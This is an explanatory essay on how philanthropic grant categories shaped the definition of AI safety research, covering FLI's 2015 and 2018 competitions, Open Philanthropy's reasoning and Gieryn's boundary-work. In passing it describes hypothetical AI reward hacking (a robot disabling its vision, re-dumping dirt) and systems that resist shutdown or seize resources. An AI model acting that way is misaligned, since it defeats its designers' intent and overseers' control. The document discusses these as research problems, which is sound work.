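# How philanthropic grant categories drew the boundaries of AI safety research

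## How can a grant category define a field?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers, companies and governments all use the term, but they disagree about which harms it covers. In the broad usage, it covers any damage an AI system may do, including discrimination and disinformation from systems already on the market. In a narrower usage, it means preventing disasters large enough to set back civilisation (global catastrophic risks), and people who use it this way mostly worry about systems more capable than today's. Since 2015, a handful of wealthy philanthropic funders who back the narrower usage have paid for much of the research called AI safety. These existential-risk funders support AI work mainly to prevent human extinction or something close to it. They publish focus areas, which are standing headings under which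 they make grants, and calls for proposals, which invite applications on stated topics. Each time they write one, they have to decide what work it covers.

Some kinds of work fit those headings far more easily than others. Fairness research measures and reduces unjust differences in how automated systems treat groups of people, such as when a bank's scoring software turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with the same repayment record. Content moderation, which companies often call "trust and safety", means detecting and limiting harmful material on platforms and in what AI models produce. For example, a filter might catch a threat posted under a schoolchild's video. Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. If a manager asks a scheduling assistant to get rid of the clashes in her diary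 and it declines every invitation, the clashes are gone, but she didn't want to miss all her meetings. Alignment researchers worry about that kind of mistake in systems that nobody can easily correct afterwards.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest of them. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and said it had given more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It counted more than 320 AI grants, worth more than $450 million, in a 2025 version of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the web page for its AI focus area. That figure is probably well out of date, since outside compilers guess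 at about $400 million for 2025 alone in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies and makes grants. Its 2015 AI safety grant competition was an early attempt to describe in a public call what such research might be. FLI has also been a grantee, receiving $347,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in the second half of 2020.

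SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, which a changing group of outside assessors evaluates, and passes recommendations to donors. The most important donor is Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. It expects to distribute $63.64 million in the main round of 2026, up from an advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The main round also funds work outside AI, such as the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, and SFF does not report the AI share separately. Three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, have their own budgets. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), put the AI share of 2025 funding at about $29 million out of $34 million. The tally assigns each of the 89 recommended organisations to one or two causes based on its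 website, so the figure is an informed guess, though the range is narrow ($28.2 million to $30.6 million).

The Long-Term Future Fund, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was the small-grants funder in the group and paid individuals and new organisations. Its parent, EA Funds, reports more than 820 grants across all causes since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund's remit was the long-run future in general, but a departing manager remarks in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it had in practice become mostly a fund for AI risk. It closed in 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, whose name uses Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

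These funders' money and decisions overlap, so their totals should not be added together and their agreement is not independent. Many grants in SFF's 2026 list combine money from Tallinn with money from Moskovitz, who is also Coefficient's main backer. The Long-Term Future Fund is sending much of its remaining balance through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses SFF's evaluation method and has Tallinn and Moskovitz among its donors.

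### Where the sorting happens

A funder rules out much research before anyone reads a proposal, because it first chooses which causes to support. Open Philanthropy chose them by asking how important, neglected and tractable a problem was. The older version of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes misuse, accidents and "harmful societal effects", provided they "could plausibly reach the level of global catastrophic risks". This covers many kinds of harm but excludes harms on a smaller scale. Someone who studies biased hiring software cannot contest this limit in an application, because there is no call for proposals that fits her work. She can argue publicly that the funder has the wrong priorities, or look for money elsewhere.

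Research that falls outside one grant category may still be funded by the same organisation under another. In 2026 Coefficient opened a separate call on AI and global health, worth $10 million to $30 million, with particular attention to risks and benefits for people in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). A study of how AI affects poor patients may well qualify for this money without fitting Coefficient's catastrophic-risk heading. Whether the study counts as AI safety then depends on the heading, regardless of the size of the grant.

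The next filter is the wording of the call. The global health call excludes "AI for good" projects that build new tools for particular health outcomes, so a team with a diagnostic app is ineligible even though its work involves both AI and health. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical AI safety call listed 21 research areas, and its AI governance call listed six. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page excludes biosecurity and nuclear work for now, except where it intersects with AI.

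A researcher can reword a project to fit a grant category. For example, a scholar of nuclear command can propose to study how AI affects nuclear command. The rewording may change only the proposal's summary, or it may change what the scholar works on for the next two years, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. Funders may even ask for such changes. Open Philanthropy kept its technical application form open for about three months after the deadline, mainly for applicants it had told to "revise and resubmit".

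Some conditions are unrelated to subject matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) will not recommend a grant to an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money on the researcher's behalf. To guarantee a place in the round, an applicant must also first win a "Speculation Grant" from one of several trusted individuals picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. Over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, but that figure excludes applicants who never reached evaluation, so it doesn't show how many this condition kept out.

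The choice of reviewers can matter more than the text of the call. Donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) state priorities, but its assessors are free to depart from them. In 2025 it used twelve assessors in three tracks, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman for a Fairness Track. "Fairness" has a wider sense here than in fairness research. SFF asks how AI can "empower the disempowered" and worries about the concentration of wealth and power. Yet its grants for that year include $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, and "responsible AI" is a label more common among researchers who study present harms than among those who study extinction. SFF does not attribute the grant to a particular track, so it is unclear whether the Fairness reviewers recommended it. Either way,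 SFF's funding divides the two kinds of research less strictly than a summary of its mission would suggest.

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the sort of work they funded, such as running organisations or researching AI safety, and only a minority of it on grants. Such people can tell good work from bad, but relying on them also gave the field's current members a large say in who joined it. Applicants seldom learn where such judges draw the line, though the fund did publish lists of fictionalised cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Merit was not the only criterion. The fund's departing manager writes that grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy created legal risk for the parent charity, and that over time he found himself shaping what he would consider around the charity's operations.

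A researcher facing unsympathetic reviewers can flag her application for another track, if there is one, or apply again. SFF warns past grantees that its assessors change from round to round and may well disagree with their predecessors, which is equally a reason for rejected applicants to try again.

Budgets also help define a field, though less visibly than eligibility rules. For 2026, SFF planned $10 million to $20 million for its Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for each of its Fairness and Freedom tracks. The Transformative AI Fund will consider "flourishing futures" and the moral standing of digital minds, but expects these to be a small minority of its grants. A topic can therefore be eligible but have very little money available. Applicants can respond by asking for less. The Transformative AI Fund's grants will typically be under $150,000, which suits an individual or a pilot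 project but is not much use to a university group with six salaries to pay.

The last stage is renewal and reporting. A past SFF grant does not carry over; the grantee applies again, to different people, and has a reason to keep the work recognisable under the heading under which it was funded before. Reports then label work already done. EA Funds plans quarterly breakdowns of the new fund's grants by cause area. The outside tally of SFF's 2025 round shows how much discretion such labelling involves, since its author had to decide from websites what each organisation was for. The author had also seen many earlier grantees turn mainly to AI in the previous year or two. They may have done so to get funding, but they may equally have changed their minds about what mattered as they watched AI advance.

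### Boundary-work

Sociologists call the activity of settling what belongs to a field "boundary-work". Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noted that philosophers had long failed to find the essential feature that separates science from everything else, yet people separate the two every day without much trouble. One of his examples is a funder, the US National Science Foundation, which adopts standards to ensure that "some physicists but no psychics get funded". He proposed studying how scientists describe science when they want something, instead of asking what science essentially is. He defined boundary-work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science's methods, people and values to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity.

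Gieryn's main case is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science against two rivals, the Church and the practical engineers. Against the Church, Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful. Against the engineers, he presented it as theoretical, and as a form of high culture that needed no practical justification. Gieryn does not conclude that Tyndall was insincere, because science has both sides, and Tyndall emphasized whichever one set it apart from the rival he was facing. The other case that bears on funding is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character. Edinburgh's anatomists argued that the phrenologists' claims were too vague to test and that their motives were religious and political. The phrenologist George Combe replied with his own definition of science, which made him as good a scientist as they were. He lost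 this argument over definitions, and as a result the university refused him its chair of logic and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

Gieryn's concept of boundary-work fits grant categories well in that the lines they draw have material consequences, even when nobody has acted in bad faith. The fit is awkward, though, because Gieryn's scientists were mostly seeking support from the public and its politicians, whereas here the funders write the descriptions. A funder who lists what it will fund may be doing only that, without making any claim about what science is.

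### Three different claims

The statements "we do not fund this", "this is less urgent", and "this is not AI safety" are easy to confuse, but they call for different replies. "We do not fund this" is a budget decision, with little to dispute as long as the funder keeps to it. "This is less urgent" is a ranking, partly empirical and partly moral, which a critic can challenge with evidence about who is being harmed and how badly. "This is not AI safety" is a claim about what the term means, which no single funder has the authority to settle.

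"We do not fund this", "this is outside the field" and "this is unimportant" are separate claims, and none implies the others. The Transformative AI Fund excludes most biosecurity work. EA Funds attributes this to fewer opportunities and limited in-house expertise, neither of which implies that pandemics are unimportant. A funder can also support work without placing it in the field. For example, SFF ran a separate round in 2026 for work on climate change, most of which nobody would call AI safety.

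Open Philanthropy usually describes other AI harms as less urgent, without defining them as outside the field. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, say that the organisation has focused since its early days on the highest-stakes risks, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of control over AI systems, and that reducing these is the most important way it can help. They add that proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms often seems to them overly restrictive. People who work on present harms have reason to object to this, but it is a position on policy and not a definition of the field. The organisation was almost diffident in an earlier piece, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), which observed that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI, "for understandable reasons". Open Philanthropy was describing itself as a minority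 within a larger field.

Explicit statements that something "is not AI safety" are much harder to find. The closest example is a definition that leaves some work out. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023), which drew on people from the Long-Term Future Fund, introduces "technical AI safety research" as work that may lower the chance of future AI systems becoming uncontrollable or otherwise posing catastrophic risks, and mentions no other kind. It then contrasts the tens of thousands of researchers who advance AI capabilities with the fewer than a thousand who work specifically on AI safety and related policy. It is unclear where a fairness researcher would fit in that count. The fund leaves her out without arguing that her work falls outside the field, whereas the anatomists argued against Combe.

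Funders mostly said that they did not fund certain work or that it was less urgent, but many readers concluded that the work was not AI safety. Titles may partly explain this. Open Philanthropy carefully named its focus area "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but its 2025 call was headed "technical AI safety". A newcomer who read the 21 research areas under that heading could easily mistake a list of what one funder wanted to support for a definition of the field. The calls and definitions that researchers, other funders and governments went on to write would show whether they read it that way.

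## What did the 2015 AI safety grant competition admit?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a 79-person conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the conference led to an open letter that more than 8,600 people signed, a document setting out research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to fund such research. FLI then announced a competition for about $6 million of the money, for projects lasting up to three years. That was a large sum for the subject at the time. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the small groups already working on it, each had an annual budget of about $1 million.

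### The eligibility rule

In the call, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the only test of subject matter was whether research focused on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. As a rule of thumb, any project that met this test was eligible, even if the call did not name its topic. Almost any study of AI's social effects can claim to make AI more beneficial, so the rule excluded little apart from ordinary work on building more capable systems.

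The examples were also broad. Under computer science, FLI listed verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't behave in unwanted ways. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the published version of the priorities document, illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner. A robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Security concerns deliberate attacks, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

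Other topics in the call had little to do with engineering. The law and ethics topics included liability for autonomous systems, a possible ban on some autonomous weapons, the trade-offs a driverless car should make, and privacy under surveillance. The economics topics were labour-market forecasting, labour-market policy and how a society with little employment could flourish. FLI also offered to fund summer schools for graduate students, short courses for journalists and policymakers, and research centres on AI policy. It set no fixed budget for each area, but very roughly expected to spend 50 per cent on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education.

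In Gieryn's terms, research that makes AI more capable was on the other side of this boundary. FLI described the new work as an expansion of the field of AI, which had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". The call does not separate catastrophic harms from smaller ones, and it does not contain the phrase "AI safety". Musk used the phrase when he announced his donation, according to FLI's announcement of the winners, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). FLI's annual report refers to "37 AI safety research teams", and the Future of Life Institute's archive page for the awards is now titled *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. FLI seems to have settled on the label only after it had chosen the topics. The label therefore covered a study of tax policy in an automated economy.

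### Two narrowing clauses

Among eligible proposals, the Future of Life Institute gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could meet this preference by studying advanced future AI directly, or by working on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term one. The second option made it easier for people with an existing research programme to meet the preference, because it is hard to prove that work on a problem such as unreliable image recognition is not a first step towards a long-term solution.

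The preference suited some disciplines better than others. Russell and colleagues divide their priorities into short-term and long-term halves, and economics, liability, privacy and autonomous weapons have headings only in the short-term half. The long-term half consists of verification, validity, security and control again, applied to systems that might improve themselves, resist being switched off or acquire resources their designers never meant them to have. Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of such systems is enough to justify a modest research effort, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A labour economist could connect her work to far more capable AI, but she would have to make that connection herself because it isn't in the priorities document.

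The other clause concerned funding from elsewhere. FLI intended its grants to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding", and wanted to pay for work that was too long-term, speculative or far from the mainstream to find support. It warned that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor one for the US National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or corporate laboratories, and vice versa. Open Philanthropy used a similar test of neglectedness to choose causes, but FLI applied its test to individual proposals. The test did not depend on how serious a harm was, so a researcher studying biased credit scoring might have convinced the reviewers that the harm was grave and still seemed better suited to the National Science Foundation.

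FLI does not seem to have enforced this clause strictly. It awarded $200,000 to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool that had already been used in the safety analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A conventional funder might well have supported this work. Open Philanthropy, which contributed to the competition, wrote that it was relatively likely that some of the winning projects would have received money elsewhere.

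### The 37 awards

Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words (longer for a research centre). A panel screened these and invited some applicants to submit full proposals, which expert reviewers assessed before a final ranking. Kumar reports that 37 teams won from nearly 300 applicants, or about one in eight. The applicants had asked for $105 million in total.

The annual report of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a total of $7.1 million for the awards, but the individual amounts it lists add up to $6.7 million, and FLI's archive page gives $6.5 million. The table uses the individual amounts and places each award in a category based on its title and summary. The policy category includes forecasting and research strategy, and the education category includes conferences, as in FLI's own list.

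| Subject | Expected share | Awards | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 24 | $3.83 million | 57% |
| Policy | 20% | 4 | $1.77 million | 26% |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 5 | $0.66 million | 10% |
| Education | 15% | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Computer science's apparent gain at the expense of law, ethics and economics depends on how one classifies three projects, worth $675,000 together, that aimed to build ethical principles into machines. The table counts them as computer science because of their methods, but the call listed machine ethics under law and ethics. Moving them would reduce computer science to 47 per cent and raise law, ethics and economics to 20 per cent. Those shares are close to what FLI expected, with law, ethics and economics if anything slightly above. The shortfall in education is more robust, since the four awards under that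 heading together came to less than half the expected share.

Most of the policy money went to a single grant. Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford received $1.5 million, the most the call allowed, for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on the long-term impacts of AI. The other three policy grants went to Seth Baum ($100,000), to model how people might build artificial superintelligence; Owen Cotton-Barratt ($119,670), to work out which safety projects to fund first; and Katja Grace ($49,310), for AI Impacts, which studies when machines might match human abilities. All four grants concern AI at or above human level.

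The preference for the long term is much weaker in the rest of the list. Across all 37 awards, about a dozen refer in their titles or summaries to machines as intelligent as people or more so. These received a little over 40 per cent of the money, and more than half of that went to Bostrom's centre. The largest ordinary project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, who wanted AI systems to infer from people's behaviour what they value, while allowing for the fact that people often fail to get what they want. But the competition also funded other computer scientists, including Fuxin Li, who studied when image-recognition networks make mistakes, and Benjamin Rubinstein, who planned tools for finding security weaknesses in learning systems already in use.

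Budgets affected the selection too. FLI initially advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but later advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and ten of the 32 project grants were for less than that. Open Philanthropy suspected that this advice, combined with the length of the full proposal, may have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. It thought this might partly explain why deep learning, then at the cutting edge of AI, was under-represented among the winners, but it had no opportunity to ask those who withdrew.

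### The absence of fairness research

Neither fairness nor discrimination appears in the call. Russell and colleagues come closest when they remark that inequality caused by automation "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". That remark appears under labour-market forecasting and concerns who loses income when jobs disappear. They do not list automated systems that treat similar people differently as a research problem. Neither document mentions content moderation.

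The awards follow the same pattern. None of the 37 project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* proposes fairness research. The word "bias" appears, but it refers to flaws in human reasoning. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University hoped people would notice their own partiality by comparing their moral judgements with a machine's. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality planned a workshop to help AI students overcome cognitive biases. Michael Wooldridge's code of ethics for AI research might have covered discrimination, but he singled out medicine, autonomous vehicles and automated trading. The call included privacy, but no project is devoted to it, though David Parkes at Harvard included privacy-preserving algorithms in his.

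A fairness project would nonetheless have been eligible. Lending software that meets its specification but is still biased is a good example of what FLI meant by a failure of validity. A researcher could even have argued that such work deserved priority, because an engineer who cannot specify fair treatment for a loan has little hope of specifying human values for something far more powerful. The rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether nobody submitted a fairness project or the reviewers preferred other proposals. Some applicants did tell Open Philanthropy that they were unsure what was eligible. A fairness researcher who saw a long list of examples without her subject may have assumed that the competition was not for her.

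The Future of Life Institute funded some work on present-day problems. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons, which she called "a pressing issue now" in her summary in the institute's list. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study how trading algorithms, which already dominated many financial markets, could destabilise them. Peter Asaro received $116,974 to study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Since reviewers accepted these projects, a preference for long-term problems does not fully explain why fairness is missing.

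### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, roughly a sixth of the total, to Musk's money so that FLI could fund more of the proposals. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy welcomed the breadth of the winning projects, which ranged from learning human values to economic impacts and autonomous weapons. It considered the field too young for anyone to be confident about which directions would matter.

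Open Philanthropy's influence on the selection began before it had committed the money. One of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the review panel. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy recalled that he had argued for 11 of the initial proposals and that ten of them advanced to the second round. Four of the ten won grants, four were rejected, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy had the impression, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. If that is right, more than a tenth of the awards depended on one adviser's support, which no applicant could have foreseen from the wording of the call.

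The 2017 review also suggests that Open Philanthropy would have chosen a narrower set of projects on its own. Open Philanthropy identified four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more that it might have funded directly. It thought it unlikely that it would have wanted to fund six policy and strategy projects, and somewhat likely that at least some of them would have gone ahead without the competition. It had similar doubts about how much difference the money had made for eight grants to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

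Open Philanthropy expressed low confidence in its judgements of the nine promising projects and the six policy projects because it had not evaluated any of them in depth, and it did not name the six. It later funded AI governance itself, so it may have had reservations about these particular projects but not about policy research in general. The review was not independent. It relied heavily on the impressions of Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document and helped FLI run the competition before he became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks. FLI's staff also read the review before publication.

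Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried about relabelling, where researchers present work they would have done anyway as relevant to AI safety. It contrasted such work with attempts to solve "open problems in AI control or reliability", a description that covers two or three of the call's headings and excludes the economists. It gave no examples of relabelling, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation. The public abstracts do show applicants using the funder's language. Asaro's abstract on liability refers to systems that "supersede current capabilities", a phrase taken from the call, and Wooldridge's mentions superintelligence towards the end, after medicine, vehicles and trading. Either man may have extended his research to suit the competition, or may only have adopted the call's wording.

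The call for proposals made it easy to relabel existing work because it gave priority to near-term research that could serve as a first step. The small size of the grants probably contributed. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. A professor who cannot hire anyone to start a new line of research will naturally spend the money on the current one. FLI had encouraged researchers to enter areas that were new to them and did not require earlier publications on the subject, but its grants gave them little money to make the switch.

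FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation on whichever areas proved most promising. Its next call for AI grant proposals came in 2018.

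## Why did funders narrow to catastrophic risk?

The Future of Life Institute's first competition covered autonomous weapons, trading algorithms and liability law. Open Philanthropy helped fund those awards but chose a narrower subject for its own grants. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, explained why in a May 2016 essay subtitled *The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He called the decision a bet. The organisation planned to put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other focus area, although he wasn't sure it would find much to fund.

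Karnofsky described his views as fairly, but not perfectly, representative of his colleagues'. In a 2024 guide to its staff's writings, Open Philanthropy said it had no "institutional view" on AI. The essay is still a detailed record of why the programme chose its initial focus, and the organisation kept much of that reasoning in its later statements.

### Karnofsky's three tests

The first test, importance, combined the size of the stakes with the chance that they would arise. Karnofsky estimated, with "moderate robustness", that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10 per cent. He was more confident that it was at least 1 per cent. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was over a century away.

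On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations devoted to reducing the risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. The one comparable private funder, Elon Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

His biggest reservation had long been tractability, meaning whether money spent now could achieve anything. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done in 2016 would be useless by then. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, in which case the methods might not change that much, and researchers had persuaded him that some problems were worth working on whenever it arrived.

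He then divided the risks into three kinds. Misuse risks come from authoritarian governments, terrorists or others who use powerful AI to do harm. Accident risks come from systems that pursue a goal their designers specified badly, or that fail in unfamiliar conditions. "Other risks" come from the widespread use of AI, without any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality and job prospects.

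Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to work on the other risks because Karnofsky expected them to develop gradually, giving society time to respond. He also thought they would do less extreme damage, with a lower chance of global catastrophe, and were somewhat less neglected. He added that all this could easily change as the organisation learned more.

These reasons apply better to automation than to discrimination, which Karnofsky did not discuss. Gradual onset is reassuring when a harm has barely begun, because there is time to act, but it does not help a loan applicant whom a bank's software has already rejected. The argument from lower stakes does apply to such cases, since no number of unfair loan decisions is likely to set back civilisation.

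Karnofsky also wrote that the risks he had in mind "do not apply to today's AI systems". He thought those systems did considerable good and posed few risks, and that regulating them would probably be unhelpful. He was interested in surveillance, driverless cars and job losses, and saw the chance to help with them as a side benefit of the programme, but he thought the programme mattered mostly because of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy could therefore fund a study of an existing system if the work might help with a later, more powerful one. This is a different reason from wanting to help the people the existing system affects.

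### A worked example

Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy worked in an "expected-value framework", which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. He made the argument in words. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show which inputs matter.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and must choose between preventing a remote catastrophe and reducing biased lending. There is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous technology arrives and, if it does, a 5 per cent chance that it causes a catastrophe, so the overall probability is 0.5 per cent. The catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 5,000 units. That is 2.5 times the harm from biased lending, which is certain to do 2,000 units.

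Accounting for neglect widens the gap, because other funders already spend $10 million on the catastrophe and $50 million on biased lending. Under a simple assumption of diminishing returns, the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to existing spending, so the funder divides each expected harm by that spending in millions. This gives a score of 500 for the catastrophe and 40 for biased lending. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

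| Change | Remote catastrophe | Biased lending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 40 |
| The technology causes a catastrophe in 0.2% of cases, not 5% | 20 | 40 |
| Others spend $200 million on the catastrophe, not $10 million | 25 | 40 |
| A dollar does 20 times as much good against biased lending | 500 | 800 |
| The catastrophe is 100 times as bad | 50,000 | 40 |

Three of the four changes reverse the ranking. It would be hard to settle with evidence whether the true figure in the second row is 5 per cent or 0.2 per cent, because nobody has observed the technology. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident very likely overall, and he reported "very large differences of opinion" about it among the people he consulted.

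The last row matters most for a funder who counts future generations. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that its AI focus area belonged to a portfolio motivated by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally. On that view, the loss from a catastrophe that ends civilisation includes everything that would have followed. With stakes 100 times as high, other funders would have to spend more than $12.5 billion on the catastrophe before biased lending ranked higher. So two people who agree about every probability and budget can still rank the problems differently if they give different weight to people who do not exist yet.

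The calculation leaves out the possibility that a grant makes things worse. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2020 account, gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 40 units, but if it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, that falls to 20. He said he ran into this problem more often in AI governance than in, for example, technical alignment work. Tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. A consistent funder would apply the same discount to grants on catastrophic risk in general, where it can take decades to find out whether a grant helped.

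### Accidents as the subject of AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June, a month after Karnofsky's essay, listed technical problems that researchers could start on at once. Its six co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They focused on accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world ...", and noted that people often called the effort to reduce such risks "AI safety".

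"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away somebody's phone because its designers cannot check every decision (scalable oversight). While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

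None of these accidents is a catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues wanted to prevent small accidents for their own sake as well as large ones, and they thought that talk of superintelligent machines was unnecessary and often imprecise. They set their boundary by the cause of the harm, whereas Karnofsky had set his by its size. Their boundary therefore included a machine accidentally breaking a vase but excluded a terrorist deliberately misusing a powerful AI system.

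In its introduction, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" strongly supports research on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but then turns to accidents and gives "AI safety" as another name for reducing them. Near the end, it lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", with a line or so on each, and calls this research urgent and promising. A reader could therefore cite the paper for a definition of AI safety that includes fairness or for one limited to accidents.

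The definition of accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't clearly exclude fairness, because biased lending software can be an unintended and harmful result of poor design. Some of the research the paper suggests also comes close to the topics it excludes. Its section on distributional shift proposes a speech recogniser that could detect when it was likely to be wrong, with accented speech as one test case. It also mentions a language model that confidently produces offensive text, which a platform would treat as a content moderation problem. The researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later criticised the paper's framing as too narrow.

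*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented its list as one class of problem among several, but Open Philanthropy soon pointed to the paper as a guide to its own funding preferences. Karnofsky (2016), in a note of the same title, recommended it to anyone who wanted to know "what sorts of research we would be most excited to fund". Two days later, he or a colleague added a link to it in the May essay, in the passage on work on technical problems that might reduce accident risks.

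In the same note, Karnofsky disclosed that four of the six co-authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He worried in his essay that the organisation might be in an "echo chamber" in which its closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced its views. Because of these ties, the paper was weak independent evidence that the programme was tractable. But several of the problems it described already had a literature in machine learning, so there was other reason to think they were real.

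To hear views from outside its own circle, Open Philanthropy had asked to talk to 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. By the time of the essay, it had spoken to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers it suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Most of those it spoke to had not thought much about the question. The interviews suggested that AI researchers would not dismiss the subject, but were a poor test of whether it deserved priority over present harms, because Open Philanthropy had not set out to consult people who studied discrimination or labour.

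### The 2018 call for AGI safety

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had less money left for its second round of grants and was stricter about the subject. FLI wrote in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that AI safety had "expanded considerably" since 2015, with more institutions, research groups and possible sources of funding. It said that many of the newcomers worked on immediate or fairly short-term issues, and that relatively few resources went to problems that would become crucial if researchers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI able to outperform humans on all cognitive tasks. FLI therefore limited the competition to AGI.

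This is Karnofsky's neglectedness test, applied within AI safety. FLI left short-term issues to others, and it counted as short-term any problem that arises as people apply existing kinds of AI more widely, not just present harms. That would include much of the agenda of Amodei and colleagues, who wanted experiments on the machine learning of the time.

AGI relevance was a preference in 2015, but in 2018 a proposal had to be "AGI-relevant" to be eligible. An applicant whose project was not directly about AGI had to explain clearly why it was "a necessary stepping stone" towards safe and beneficial AGI. A labour economist could previously qualify by showing that her work would make AI more beneficial. Now she also had to show that it was necessary for AGI to turn out well, which few people in any field could honestly claim about a three-year project.

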